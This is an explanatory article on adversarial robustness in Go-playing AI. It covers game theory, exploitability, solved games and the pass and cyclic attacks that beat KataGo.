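# Can a superhuman game-playing AI be made robust against every opponent?

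## How do Go programs choose their moves, and what counts as attacking one?

Go is a two-player board game in which each side tries to surround more of the board than the other. It has roughly 10^172 possible positions, far too many for any computer to work through. Programs got around this by learning from games against themselves, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level without studying any human games. Later programs are stronger still, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat one of the best, the free program KataGo, in more than 97% of games. Human amateurs can beat those same opponents. The result raised the question of whether anyone can make such a program robust, meaning that it holds up even against an opponent built solely to beat it.

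### The rules that matter

Black and White take turns, starting with Black, placing stones on the empty points of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 points. Stones of one color that touch along the lines (diagonals do not count) form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes all of its stones off the board. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, so four enemy stones capture it. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move.

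Some groups cannot be captured. An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of empty points, that a group encloses. If a group has only one eye, the opponent can fill the liberties outside it and then play inside the eye to capture the group. This fails against two separate eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both in one move, and a stone played into either one has no liberties and captures nothing. Players call a group with two eyes alive. KataGo's rules page (2021) gives a strict version of this idea, in which a group is "pass-alive" if the opponent could not capture it even if its owner passed every turn.

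A group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board, but it can survive by capturing one of the groups surrounding it first. When two groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, and whoever misjudges the race can lose a large part of the board. The best-known attack on Go programs, the cyclic attack, exploits this kind of misjudgment about a ring-shaped group.

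A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then counts their own stones plus the empty points that only their stones surround. White also receives komi, a bonus for moving second, which Wang and colleagues fixed at 6.5 points. The player with the higher total wins, and the margin doesn't matter. If the players divide all 361 points between them, Black needs 184 to win, since White's 177 plus komi come to 183.5.

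Human players normally finish by agreeing which stones are dead and removing them. Computer matches mostly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this step and count every stone still on the board after two consecutive passes. The version in these experiments first removes enemy stones inside pass-alive territory. A program that passes too early can therefore lose a game that two humans would have agreed it had won.

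The last rule, superko, forbids any play that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Without it, two players could capture and recapture the same stone forever. The rule usually doesn't affect play, but it occasionally forbids a recapture that a player was relying on.

### From network to move

The strongest open-source Go programs all follow the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Each is built around a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output assigns each possible next move a probability, which is a rough guide to how promising the move is. The value output estimates the chance of winning from the position. A program can play without search, which means choosing the move with the highest policy probability. This works surprisingly well, but a program plays much better if it first explores how the game might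 continue.

The program explores moves using Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree with the current position at the root and a branch for each move it considers. At each step, called a visit, it follows branches from the root until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. It adds that position, runs the network on it, and includes the new value in the average for each position along the path. The number of visits per move is the standard measure of how much a program searches.

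Which branch to follow depends on a formula. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives it in this form:

$$\text{score}(c) = V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here *c* is a candidate move, *V(c)* is the average value of the positions explored beneath it so far, *P(c)* is its policy probability, *N(c)* is the number of visits to it, and *N* is the total number of visits across all candidates. The first term favors moves that have led to good positions so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as a move receives more of the visits.

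Suppose a program has three candidate moves and has made 16 visits to them in total. The numbers are invented, and values run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win).

| Move | Policy probability | Visits so far | Average value | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

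Move B has the highest score, so the next visit goes through B. The opponent moves next, so the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, looking for the reply that is worst for itself. Suppose this path ends in a new position where B's stones are in trouble, and the network values it at only 0.25. B's average drops from 0.55 to 0.50, its visit count rises to six, and its score falls to 0.69. Move A now leads with 0.75 and gets the next visit.

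The program continues like this until its budget runs out. With a budget of 64 visits, the first goes to the root itself, and the other 63 might be split as 40 for A, 18 for B and 5 for C. The program then uses these counts to choose its move, usually the one with the most visits, which here is A. A budget of one visit covers only the root, so the program does no search.

The network's policy output guides the search and its value output evaluates the positions the search reaches, so the search can miss a deadly reply when both outputs are wrong about it. In Wu's settings, an untried move starts with a value up to 0.2 below the average of the position it comes from. If the policy output gives the deadly reply a probability of one in a thousand, the exploration bonus does not make up that 0.2 until the search has visited the position about 33,000 times, assuming the alternatives continue to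 look as good as before. Even then, the first visit to the reply helps only if the value output reflects the danger.

### Learning from self-play

The network starts with random weights, and the program improves by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself with the search switched on. Each recorded position is used to train both of the network's outputs. The policy output learns to imitate the search. In the example above, A received 40 of 63 visits, so training nudges A's probability from 0.60 toward 0.63. The value output learns to predict who won the game. Because the search plays better than the network alone, imitating it makes the network stronger, and a stronger network makes the next search better.

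KataGo's original training run produced 4.2 million games this way. To save computation, Wu had the program search deeply on only a quarter of its turns (600 visits at first, later 1,000) and recorded only those turns for training. During the deep searches, the program also mixed random noise into the policy probabilities at the root so that it sometimes tried moves it would otherwise have ignored.

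Still, both players in self-play are the same program, so they tend to play the same way, and positions that neither would steer toward may rarely come up. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and repair weaknesses that are easy to discover. It gives much less assurance about weaknesses that are harder to find.

### KataGo and what "superhuman" means

Nearly all the research on this question attacks KataGo, partly because it is free to download and partly because it is so good. It was the strongest open-source Go program when Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested defenses for it in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. It also took less computation to train than its predecessors. Wu used about 27 V100 graphics processors (GPUs) for 19 days, or roughly 513 GPU-days. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, took about fifty times as much and was slightly weaker. Part of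 the saving in computation came from training the network to make additional predictions, such as which player will own each point at the end, so that it could also learn from a lost game where on the board it was wrong. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still names KataGo as the closest practical precedent for its own work on saving computation.

KataGo gets stronger with more visits per move. Researchers measure strength in Elo ratings, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about ten games in eleven. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's best network of 2022 rated about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. With eight visits it rated about 3,063, within the world's top 500, and with 512 visits about 4,500, when the top human stood at 3,845. Tseng and colleagues estimated that a newer network, from December 2023, rated 3,951 at 64 visits,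 above the highest rating any human had ever reached, 3,877. This is the basis for the rule of thumb that about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

That threshold is a rough estimate. A lead of 74 points means winning about six games in ten against the best human on record. The figure comes from a chain of matches between programs, anchored to ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins over four top professionals, rather than from games between KataGo and champions. The estimate holds only if strength is transitive, so that if program A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. This is a reasonable assumption in ordinary play, and at 4,096 visits, a common setting in the attack experiments, the 2022 network's estimated rating is above 5,100, which leaves plenty of room for error.

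### The attack setting

An Elo rating measures average-case performance, which is how well a program does against the opponents it normally meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent most effective against it. A program can be rated far above every other player and still do terribly against that opponent.

To probe the worst case, Wang and colleagues adopted a setting that Gleave and colleagues had introduced in 2020 for simulated robots, and Tseng and colleagues kept it. Two players meet in a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The victim is the program under attack. Its network stays fixed, as it does in most software after release, so the victim learns nothing from its defeats. The adversary is an opponent trained only to beat that particular victim. It has no special powers: on its turn it places a stone or passes, like anyone else.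 (How much a victim gives up to the best possible adversary, compared with perfect play, is its exploitability.)

Attackers differ in how much they can find out about the victim beforehand. With black-box access, they can play against the victim and watch its moves but can't see inside its network. With white-box access, they can see everything, including the network's weights, and can calculate how a small change in the input would shift its outputs. The Go studies mostly assume gray-box access, which lets the attacker run the victim's network on any position and read the policy and value, but not look at the weights or compute gradients through them. The researchers chose this restriction for KataGo, whose weights anyone can download. It also prevents an attacker from using the weights to enter a copy of the victim as the adversary, which would win half the games without any training.

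Winning is not enough to count as an attack, either. Somebody could beat the victim by playing better Go, either by training a stronger KataGo or by letting the same one search for longer. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how much computing the adversary needs as well as how often it wins. They also look for a failure of transitivity, in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. This is good evidence that the adversary has found a specific flaw, because general skill would have beaten the ordinary player too.

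In the more familiar attacks on image classifiers, the attacker edits the input directly, changing pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice until the classifier gives the wrong label. A Go adversary can only reach the position it wants by legal moves, with the victim answering each one, so the victim helps to build the position in which it fails. Lan and colleagues tried something closer to the pixel approach in 2022, adding two well-chosen moves to a board and getting KataGo to play badly at fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues objected that the altered move history implied that KataGo had itself just chosen a poor move. Besides, an attacker who could dictate the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

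## What would it mean for a player to be unbeatable?

In the strictest, game-theoretic sense, an unbeatable player always gets at least the result that perfect play would guarantee, whoever the opponent is. Researchers have built such players for a few well-known games but not for full-size Go, and nobody knows how to prove that a given Go program comes close.

### Every position has a value

Go is a finite game of perfect information. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the game must end because the superko rule forbids repeating a position. In any such game, each position has a fixed value, which is the result if both sides play as well as possible from there.

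In every position of a game like chess, either one player can force a win or both can avoid losing. Textbooks credit this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1913. In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) found that he only partly deserves the credit. Zermelo did define what it means to be in a winning position, but he was more interested in how many moves the win could take, and his proof about that had a gap. László Kalmár stated the result clearly in 1928–29.

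The values can be worked out backward from the end of the game. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), a paper on solving games by computer, gives the rule in this form:

$$V(p) = \begin{cases} \text{value}(p) & \text{if the game is over at } p \\ \max_{m} \, -V(p \cdot m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *V(p)* is the value of position *p* for the player about to move, and *p·m* is the position after move *m*. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved. A player who always picks a move that reaches the maximum is playing minimax.

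In Go, a "position" has to include the history of the game because of superko. With komi at 6.5 there are no draws, so exactly one color can force a win from the empty board. For the 19x19 board, nobody has proved which color that is or how it can force the win. A perfect player with the other color still loses to another perfect player, so the strongest possible guarantee is that a program never scores below 50% when it plays each color equally often.

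### Equilibrium and exploitability

Some games call for random choices, so results have to be averages. Write *v(σ, τ)* for the average result of a player who uses strategy *σ* against an opponent who uses strategy *τ*. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, the value of the whole game is

$$v^* = \max_{\sigma} \min_{\tau} v(\sigma, \tau) = \min_{\tau} \max_{\sigma} v(\sigma, \tau)$$

The middle expression is the best result the player can guarantee against an opponent who knows the player's strategy and plays the best response to it. The last expression is the lowest result the opponent can hold the player to. The two are equal, and a pair of strategies that achieves them is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

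The opponent strategy that does the most damage to *σ* is the best response to it. Exploitability is the gap between the value of the game and what *σ* gets against that best response:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v^* - \min_{\tau} v(\sigma, \tau)$$

An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. When the two sides have different roles, as Black and White do, researchers usually average exploitability over both. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition.

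Suppose someone plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and each game is worth one point. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, gaining an average of 0.10 points a game. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.10. No mixture of the three does better than always playing paper, so the player's exploitability, the most an opponent can gain per game on average, is 0.10. Playing each option a third of the time would reduce it to zero. That strategy is unbeatable in the long run, but it also only breaks even against an opponent who plays rock every time, so being unbeatable doesn't make a player good at beating others.

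### A program that wins 99.86% of its games and is still beatable

In another simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces a multiple of four loses to correct play, because the opponent can always take enough counters to bring the total for the two moves to four. From any other number, the winning move is the one that leaves a multiple of four.

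Imagine a program that always moves first from 25 counters. It makes the winning move whenever there is one, except that with 21 counters left it takes two instead of one. In lost positions it takes one. It opens by taking one counter, leaving 24. If the opponent then takes one or two, the program never faces 21 counters and wins. If the opponent takes three, the program faces 21 and blunders by taking two, leaving 19. The opponent can then take three to leave 16 and win with correct play.

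An opponent who chooses moves at random beats this program only by picking the one right number six times in a row, which happens once in 3^6 = 729 games, so the program wins 99.86% of the time. But it loses every game against an opponent who takes three counters on every turn, even though it starts each of those games in a winning position. Its exploitability in that role is therefore as high as it can be.

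The average hides the problem because a mistake affects the average only when ordinary opponents reach it, while the best response plays for that mistake every time. More games against random opponents would estimate the 99.86% more precisely, but the figure would be no closer to the worst case.

The opponent who always takes three is not good at this game, either. Suppose a beginner takes two counters every turn, unless 12 or fewer are left and there is a winning move, in which case they make it. This beginner beats the player who always takes three, whoever starts. The program beats the beginner, who never takes three when 24 counters are left, but it loses to the player who always takes three. Strength is not transitive here, so giving each player a single rating cannot account for all three results.

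Something similar has happened with serious programs. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) studied programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet as much as they have. In the 2016 computer poker championship, the top three programs won or lost less than 0.024 big blinds per hand against each other. (The big blind is a forced opening bet, used as the unit of stakes.) Yet a simple attack won several big blinds per hand from the programs that Lisý and Bowling tested. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, so each of these programs was more exploitable than one that always folds.

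### Games where someone has met the standard

Researchers distinguish three levels of solving a game. An ultra-weak solution gives the result from the starting position if both sides play perfectly, but no strategy for achieving it. A weak solution adds a strategy that uses a reasonable amount of computing, and this is all an unbeatable player needs. A strong solution gives the result and such a strategy for every legal position.

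Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers is a draw with perfect play, and produced a strategy that never loses with either color. They first worked backward from the end of the game, computing the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Then they searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached positions in that database. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, but the proof involved searching only about 10^14 of them. The strategy must cover every move the opponent might make, but it needs only one good reply to each, so most positions could be left out of the search.

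*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) did the same for Othello, which has around 10^28 positions and is also a draw with perfect play. The computation solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions to do so. The resulting program never loses, but Takizawa does not promise that it will punish a blunder, since a draw meets the standard even when a win was available.

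Poker is harder to solve than a fully visible game of the same size, because players can't see each other's cards. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) tackled the two-player version with fixed bet sizes, which has about 3 × 10^14 decision points. Its training method aimed directly at equilibrium and took 900 core-years of computing. The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds per game.

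Since that isn't zero, they needed a way to decide when an imperfect strategy is good enough. They imagined someone playing 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, using the best response and never making a mistake. That comes to about 61 million games. Luck makes the result of a single game vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the smallest edge this person could reliably detect is roughly

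$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105$$

big blinds per game. The factor of 1.64 sets the confidence level at 95%. At an exploitability just below this, even a perfect opponent has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. Bowling and colleagues therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved."

This criterion doesn't apply to Go, because Go has no element of chance that could hide a small flaw. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, an opponent who has beaten it once can win again by repeating the game.

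### Why full-size Go is out of reach

The main obstacle is the number of positions, which is roughly 10^172 for 19x19 Go, compared with 10^28 for Othello. A proof can skip most positions, but even if it needed only the square root of Go's total, it would still have to cover 10^86.

Go quickly becomes harder to solve as the board grows. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, report exact values for boards of up to 30 points, except some single-row boards. Their program solves the 5x5 board in 16 minutes with six processor threads, while the previous record was more than five hours. They do not report a value for the 6x6 board, which has 36 points. Each point can be empty, black or white, so going from 5x5 to 6x6 adds 11 points and multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3^11, or about 177,000.

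Superko adds to the difficulty. Game solvers save a great deal of work by storing the result for a position and reusing it when another sequence of moves leads there. Under superko this can give wrong answers, since a capture that wins in one game may be illegal in another. The rule can also change a board's value. On the 4x7 board, Black can win all 28 points under the simpler ko rule used in older work, but only 12 under superko. Kharma and Schintke found the move at which the published best line of play fails. So a player that is perfect under one set of rules may be beatable under another that looks nearly the same.

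In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that deciding who wins from a given Go position on an n-by-n board is EXPTIME-complete under the basic ko rule, which forbids only the immediate recapture of a single stone. This implies that no algorithm can decide the winner for all positions on boards of every size in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n.

This is strong evidence that Go has no simple general solution, but it proves nothing about the 19x19 board, because a single board size has a finite number of positions and in principle a table could list the answer to each. The theorem also does not settle whether the empty board is easier to solve than the positions that can arise on it. In Hex, another board game, mathematicians know that the first player wins from the empty board, even at large sizes where nobody knows the winning strategy. For now, 19x19 Go cannot be solved because every known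 method would have to search far too many positions. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) still lists Go, along with chess and shogi, among the games that are far from solved.

### What KataGo's 9x9 books establish

Without a proof, the next best thing might be an extremely deep analysis. KataGo's developers publish opening books, which are large trees of positions with evaluations and recommended moves, for boards up to 9x9. They expanded the 9x9 books by about 70% in February 2026.

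Ordinary search neglects moves that the network rates as unlikely. The books correct for this by having the program find its top-ranked move in a position, then search again with that move banned so that it examines the alternatives thoroughly. The developers report that this has exposed many blind spots. The 9x9 work also uses a network trained specifically for that board and searches of up to 500,000 visits at a time.

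KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* reports that four first moves appear to be optimal, each leaving Black seven points ahead before komi under area scoring. A komi of 7 should therefore make the game a draw. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) gives some reason to trust this conclusion. Most openings that the earlier books rated as draws kept that rating, and the update reports no known major opening that was confidently rated a draw and later proved wrong. Deeper in the tree, though, some evaluations flipped from winning to losing.

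The developers acknowledge that none of this amounts to a solution. At komi 7, a correct evaluation should be a loss, a draw or a win (0%, 50% or 100%), yet some moves as early as the second have win rates far from all three. Values that look settled can also be wrong. Some lines in the 8x8 books had an apparent 50% win rate after millions of visits, but further analysis showed that they were losses. The developers are more confident about 7x7, where they suspect that a program that followed the book, and then searched hard once the book ran out, might not be far from "literally unbeatable."

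A proof would also have to cover moves that no sensible player would make. When Takizawa solved Othello, much of the computation went to positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead. Some of them took unexpectedly long to solve, possibly because the evaluation function makes large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. An opening book focused on good play gives little protection against an opponent who steers toward such positions.

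### Measuring exploitability from below

It is possible to show that a program is exploitable without solving the game. Any opponent *τ* that someone actually builds can do no more damage than the best response, so

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) \geq v^* - v(\sigma, \tau)$$

An adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on a Go player's exploitability, even though the value of 19x19 Go is unknown. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the values for Black and White add up to 1, so their average is one half. If an adversary wins a fraction *w* of its games, split evenly between the colors, the victim's exploitability is at least *w* − 0.5. At a win rate of 97%, about what Wang and colleagues achieved against KataGo, the bound would be 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

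Timbers and colleagues proposed finding such opponents by training them. Once the victim's strategy is fixed, it becomes part of the environment, so the attacker's task is an ordinary learning problem with a single learner. Their method combines a trained neural network with a tree search that can use the victim's policy to predict its replies. A later version of the paper calls it ISMCTS-BR, for "information set Monte Carlo tree search" and "best response." The information sets are needed for games like poker, where the search has to account for the hidden cards the opponent might hold.

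In games small enough to compute an exact best response, the method came fairly close to it. Against a random player of Leduc poker, a toy version of poker with six cards, the learned attacker won 86% of what an exact best response would win. In Go, the attacker learned to beat a version of AlphaZero that the team had trained, no matter how much search AlphaZero used, though more search made the exploit take longer to find.

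The exploit worked because AlphaZero passed while the attacker's dead stones were still on the board, and so lost under the computer scoring rules. AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low probability until the end of the game, and then wrongly predicted that it would win. In one case, enough search lowered the estimated value of passing to 0.23, but by then the move had so many visits that the program chose it anyway.

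### Why a failed attack proves so little

A lower bound can show that a program is weak but never that it is safe, because there may be a successful attack that nobody has tried. In chess experiments by Timbers and colleagues, the attacker learned to beat an early version of their program but failed against later ones. They think it probably failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Yet the program it was attacking was far from unbeatable, since even with search it could not beat the standard chess program Stockfish above level 5.

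Lisý and Bowling's poker attack, called local best response, uses the bets so far to work out which cards the opponent probably holds. It then chooses the action that would be most profitable if nobody bet again. They tried it on a player who calls every bet. A best response to this player wins about 50 big blinds a hand by waiting until all the cards are dealt, then betting everything whenever it is the favorite.

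| What the attacker may do | Winnings per hand (big blinds) |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 0 |
| Also bet the size of the pot or everything, in all four rounds | 34 |
| Also bet the size of the pot or everything, in the last two rounds only | 49 |

The victim is the same in every row. An evaluator who tried only the first attack would have measured zero exploitability for one of the worst strategies in poker. The third attacker had fewer options than the second but did better, because the method bets too early when it can.

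A later poker program, described in *DeepStack* (2017), beat local best response by more than 0.35 big blinds per game. According to the paper, either DeepStack is much less exploitable than earlier programs, or finding its weaknesses takes an attack that looks further ahead. An upper bound on its exploitability would settle which is true, but that requires an argument covering every possible opponent, which is why solving a game takes so much computation.

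### Standards short of perfection

Even if someone could compute the exploitability of a Go program exactly, the number might not be very useful. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, but the first is obviously the better player. A single losing line makes a deterministic program maximally exploitable, and almost every program that plays imperfectly has one.

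A useful standard has to distinguish serious flaws from minor ones. One way is to compare the program with people. Losing to a trap that no human could have seen is less serious than losing a group that an ordinary club player would have saved. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win, which would distinguish a program that loses to a clever line of play from one that resigns. A third test could be whether the program can recover from an unfamiliar position when it has more time to search. Researchers can run all three tests on the full 19x19 board without knowing who wins under perfect play.

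## How does a weak player beat a superhuman Go program?

Researchers first tried this kind of attack on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues took programs that another team had trained by self-play to control humanoid bodies, and trained an adversary against each. In one game, a runner wins by reaching a finish line and a blocker wins by preventing it. The ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary, playing as the blocker, won 86% of the time without standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact.

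To find out why, the team hid the blocker's real position from the runner and gave it a fixed, typical one instead. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the adversary in 99% of games. The adversary had been winning because of what the runner observed. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since a blocker that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1% of games.

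Each adversary trained for less than 3% as many steps as its victim. Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

Perhaps these victims lost only because they were weak. They were well below human skill, and a small error in how a humanoid body moves can be enough to make it fall. There was also some reason to expect strong players to do better. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as the players improve, which would leave little room for an opponent that beats the best players but loses to poor ones. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, using the strongest network with a reliable rating in 2022, before its developers had added any defenses.

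### How the adversary learns

Wang and colleagues kept most of KataGo's own training procedure but replaced self-play with victim-play, in which an adversary plays every game against a fixed KataGo network, the victim. The adversary trains only on its own turns, because training on the victim's turns would teach it to imitate the victim.

The adversary's network starts from random weights because gray-box access doesn't allow copying KataGo's. A random start also makes the adversary more likely to find odd strategies instead of becoming another strong Go player. Its network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's, and needs about 1/48 as much computation to evaluate a position.

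Ordinary tree search uses one network for both players, which suits self-play. In victim-play, the adversary's own network would predict KataGo's moves poorly. So when it is KataGo's turn in the search tree, the adversary runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a move from the policy probabilities. On its own turns, the adversary uses its own network and the usual search formula.

The modified search lets the adversary plan around KataGo's mistakes. In a made-up example, a trap gives the adversary a 90% chance of winning if KataGo ignores it and 10% if KataGo defends, and KataGo's policy output puts 95% probability on moves that ignore it. An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply, so with enough visits it values the trap at about 0.10. The modified search values it at 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

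The policy output accurately predicts the victim's moves only when the victim plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, choosing one move could take about 2.5 million visits. They therefore relied mainly on the version that uses only the policy output, even though it tends to underestimate a victim that searches.

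The adversary starts as a network with random weights, which loses almost every game to a superhuman program and so has few wins to learn from. KataGo's additional predictions help, because they let the adversary learn something even from a loss. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move on once it was winning more than half its games. After the main adversary reached the 2022 network, its curriculum raised the victim's search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, requiring a 75% win rate before each increase.

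### The pass attack

The first version of the paper, in 2022, reported an adversary that won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secures one corner and lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, but leaves some weak stones there. Once KataGo passes, the adversary passes too and the game ends. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area that touches stones of both colors belongs to nobody. The weak stones therefore keep most of KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

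The pass attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, its network predicted an average win of about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. An older KataGo network, also playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves and passed whenever that would win.

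Many Go players were unimpressed. In a LessWrong discussion, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, commenters objected that two humans would have agreed the weak stones were dead and given KataGo the win. Some thought KataGo was just playing by human rules. Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors, replied that KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and that it would have lost the sample games under every area-scoring rule it had supported. The team had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to people. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) added in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no built-in information about how humans play, so it was largely by luck that it was safe under human scoring.

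These replies show that KataGo made a real mistake under the rules it was using, but the mistake isn't very important to people who play Go. Wang acknowledged that the adversary was winning "via a technicality."

Others in the same discussion objected that KataGo had hardly been searching. With a reasonable number of visits, it checks what happens if both players pass, finds that it loses, and plays on. The measurements support this, as the adversary's win rate dropped to 15% when KataGo had 8 visits. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search in full won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. The attack no longer worked at 32 visits, and few people run KataGo with so little search.

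Wang and colleagues fixed the weakness by hand, adding a rule that stops the victim from passing until its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games, and the patched program was about as strong as the original.

Even this simple patch had a side effect. Sometimes two opposing groups are in a standoff called seki, where whoever moves first loses stones, so neither player should move there. When there is nothing else to play, a player should pass, but the patched program can't. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version would have lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.

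### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program, the main adversary learned to win by capturing a large group of stones. The diagram simplifies the last stage, with the adversary as White (W), KataGo as Black (B), and dots for empty points.

```
W W W W W W W
W B B B B B W
W B W W W B W
W B W . W B W
W B W W . B W
W B B B B B W
W W W W W W W
```

Black has surrounded a small white group with a closed ring of stones, and White has surrounded the ring from outside. The ring's only liberty is the empty point at the lower right of the inner area. White can play there and capture all 16 black stones. Black can't prevent this by playing there first, because that would fill the ring's last liberty while the inner white group still has a liberty at its center.

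Real rings are larger and less regular, and building one takes most of the game. A Go expert on the team went through a typical win against KataGo, which played Black with 1,600 visits. White opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, White began building a small group in one quarter of the board, and a normal player would call that group dead. Elsewhere White stayed close to the edges, which gave Black the center. The expert suspected that this helped White later, because Black was so strong in the center that it could safely ignore moves there.

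At move 74, White started using its "dead" stones to surround the black stones enclosing them, which took more than 100 moves. Meanwhile, Black's stones joined into a ring around the inner group, with no connection to Black's other groups.

Black's last chance to save the ring came at move 189. It had straightforward moves that would have saved the ring and still won the game by a huge margin. The expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that it could not save the ring. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not make up the loss.

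In games like this, KataGo's network typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often changed its prediction only one move before the capture. The network seems to misjudge the safety of groups that loop back to connect with themselves.

The expert also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary still got KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring but didn't, sometimes because it modeled KataGo as playing without search and predicted that it wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have detected the threat, but the same moves are also a normal way to finish a winning game.

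### Results with superhuman search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's settings | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the passing patch | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search, without the patch | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the patch | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, without the patch | 1,000 | 97.3% |

The matches without the patch show that the adversary was not exploiting the patch itself. The cyclic attack also avoids both complaints about the pass attack. Capturing a large group wins under human rules as well as computer rules, and 4,096 visits is 32 times the roughly 128 that Wang and colleagues estimate this network needs for superhuman play. The adversary still won most of its games when KataGo had ten million visits. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train the KataGo network.

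The attack tends to win or lose by a large margin, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows ten games against an opponent using 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The attack also needs space, and on boards smaller than 12x12 the adversary did not build rings or win.

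### Beating KataGo and losing to a beginner

The adversary is still weak at Go. Tony Wang, a novice, played it once with each color and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, he also beat the pass adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The team then put the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level.

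The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because its search predicted the human's replies using KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much. The adversary already did poorly against some other KataGo networks, including an early one that was far weaker than the 2022 network.

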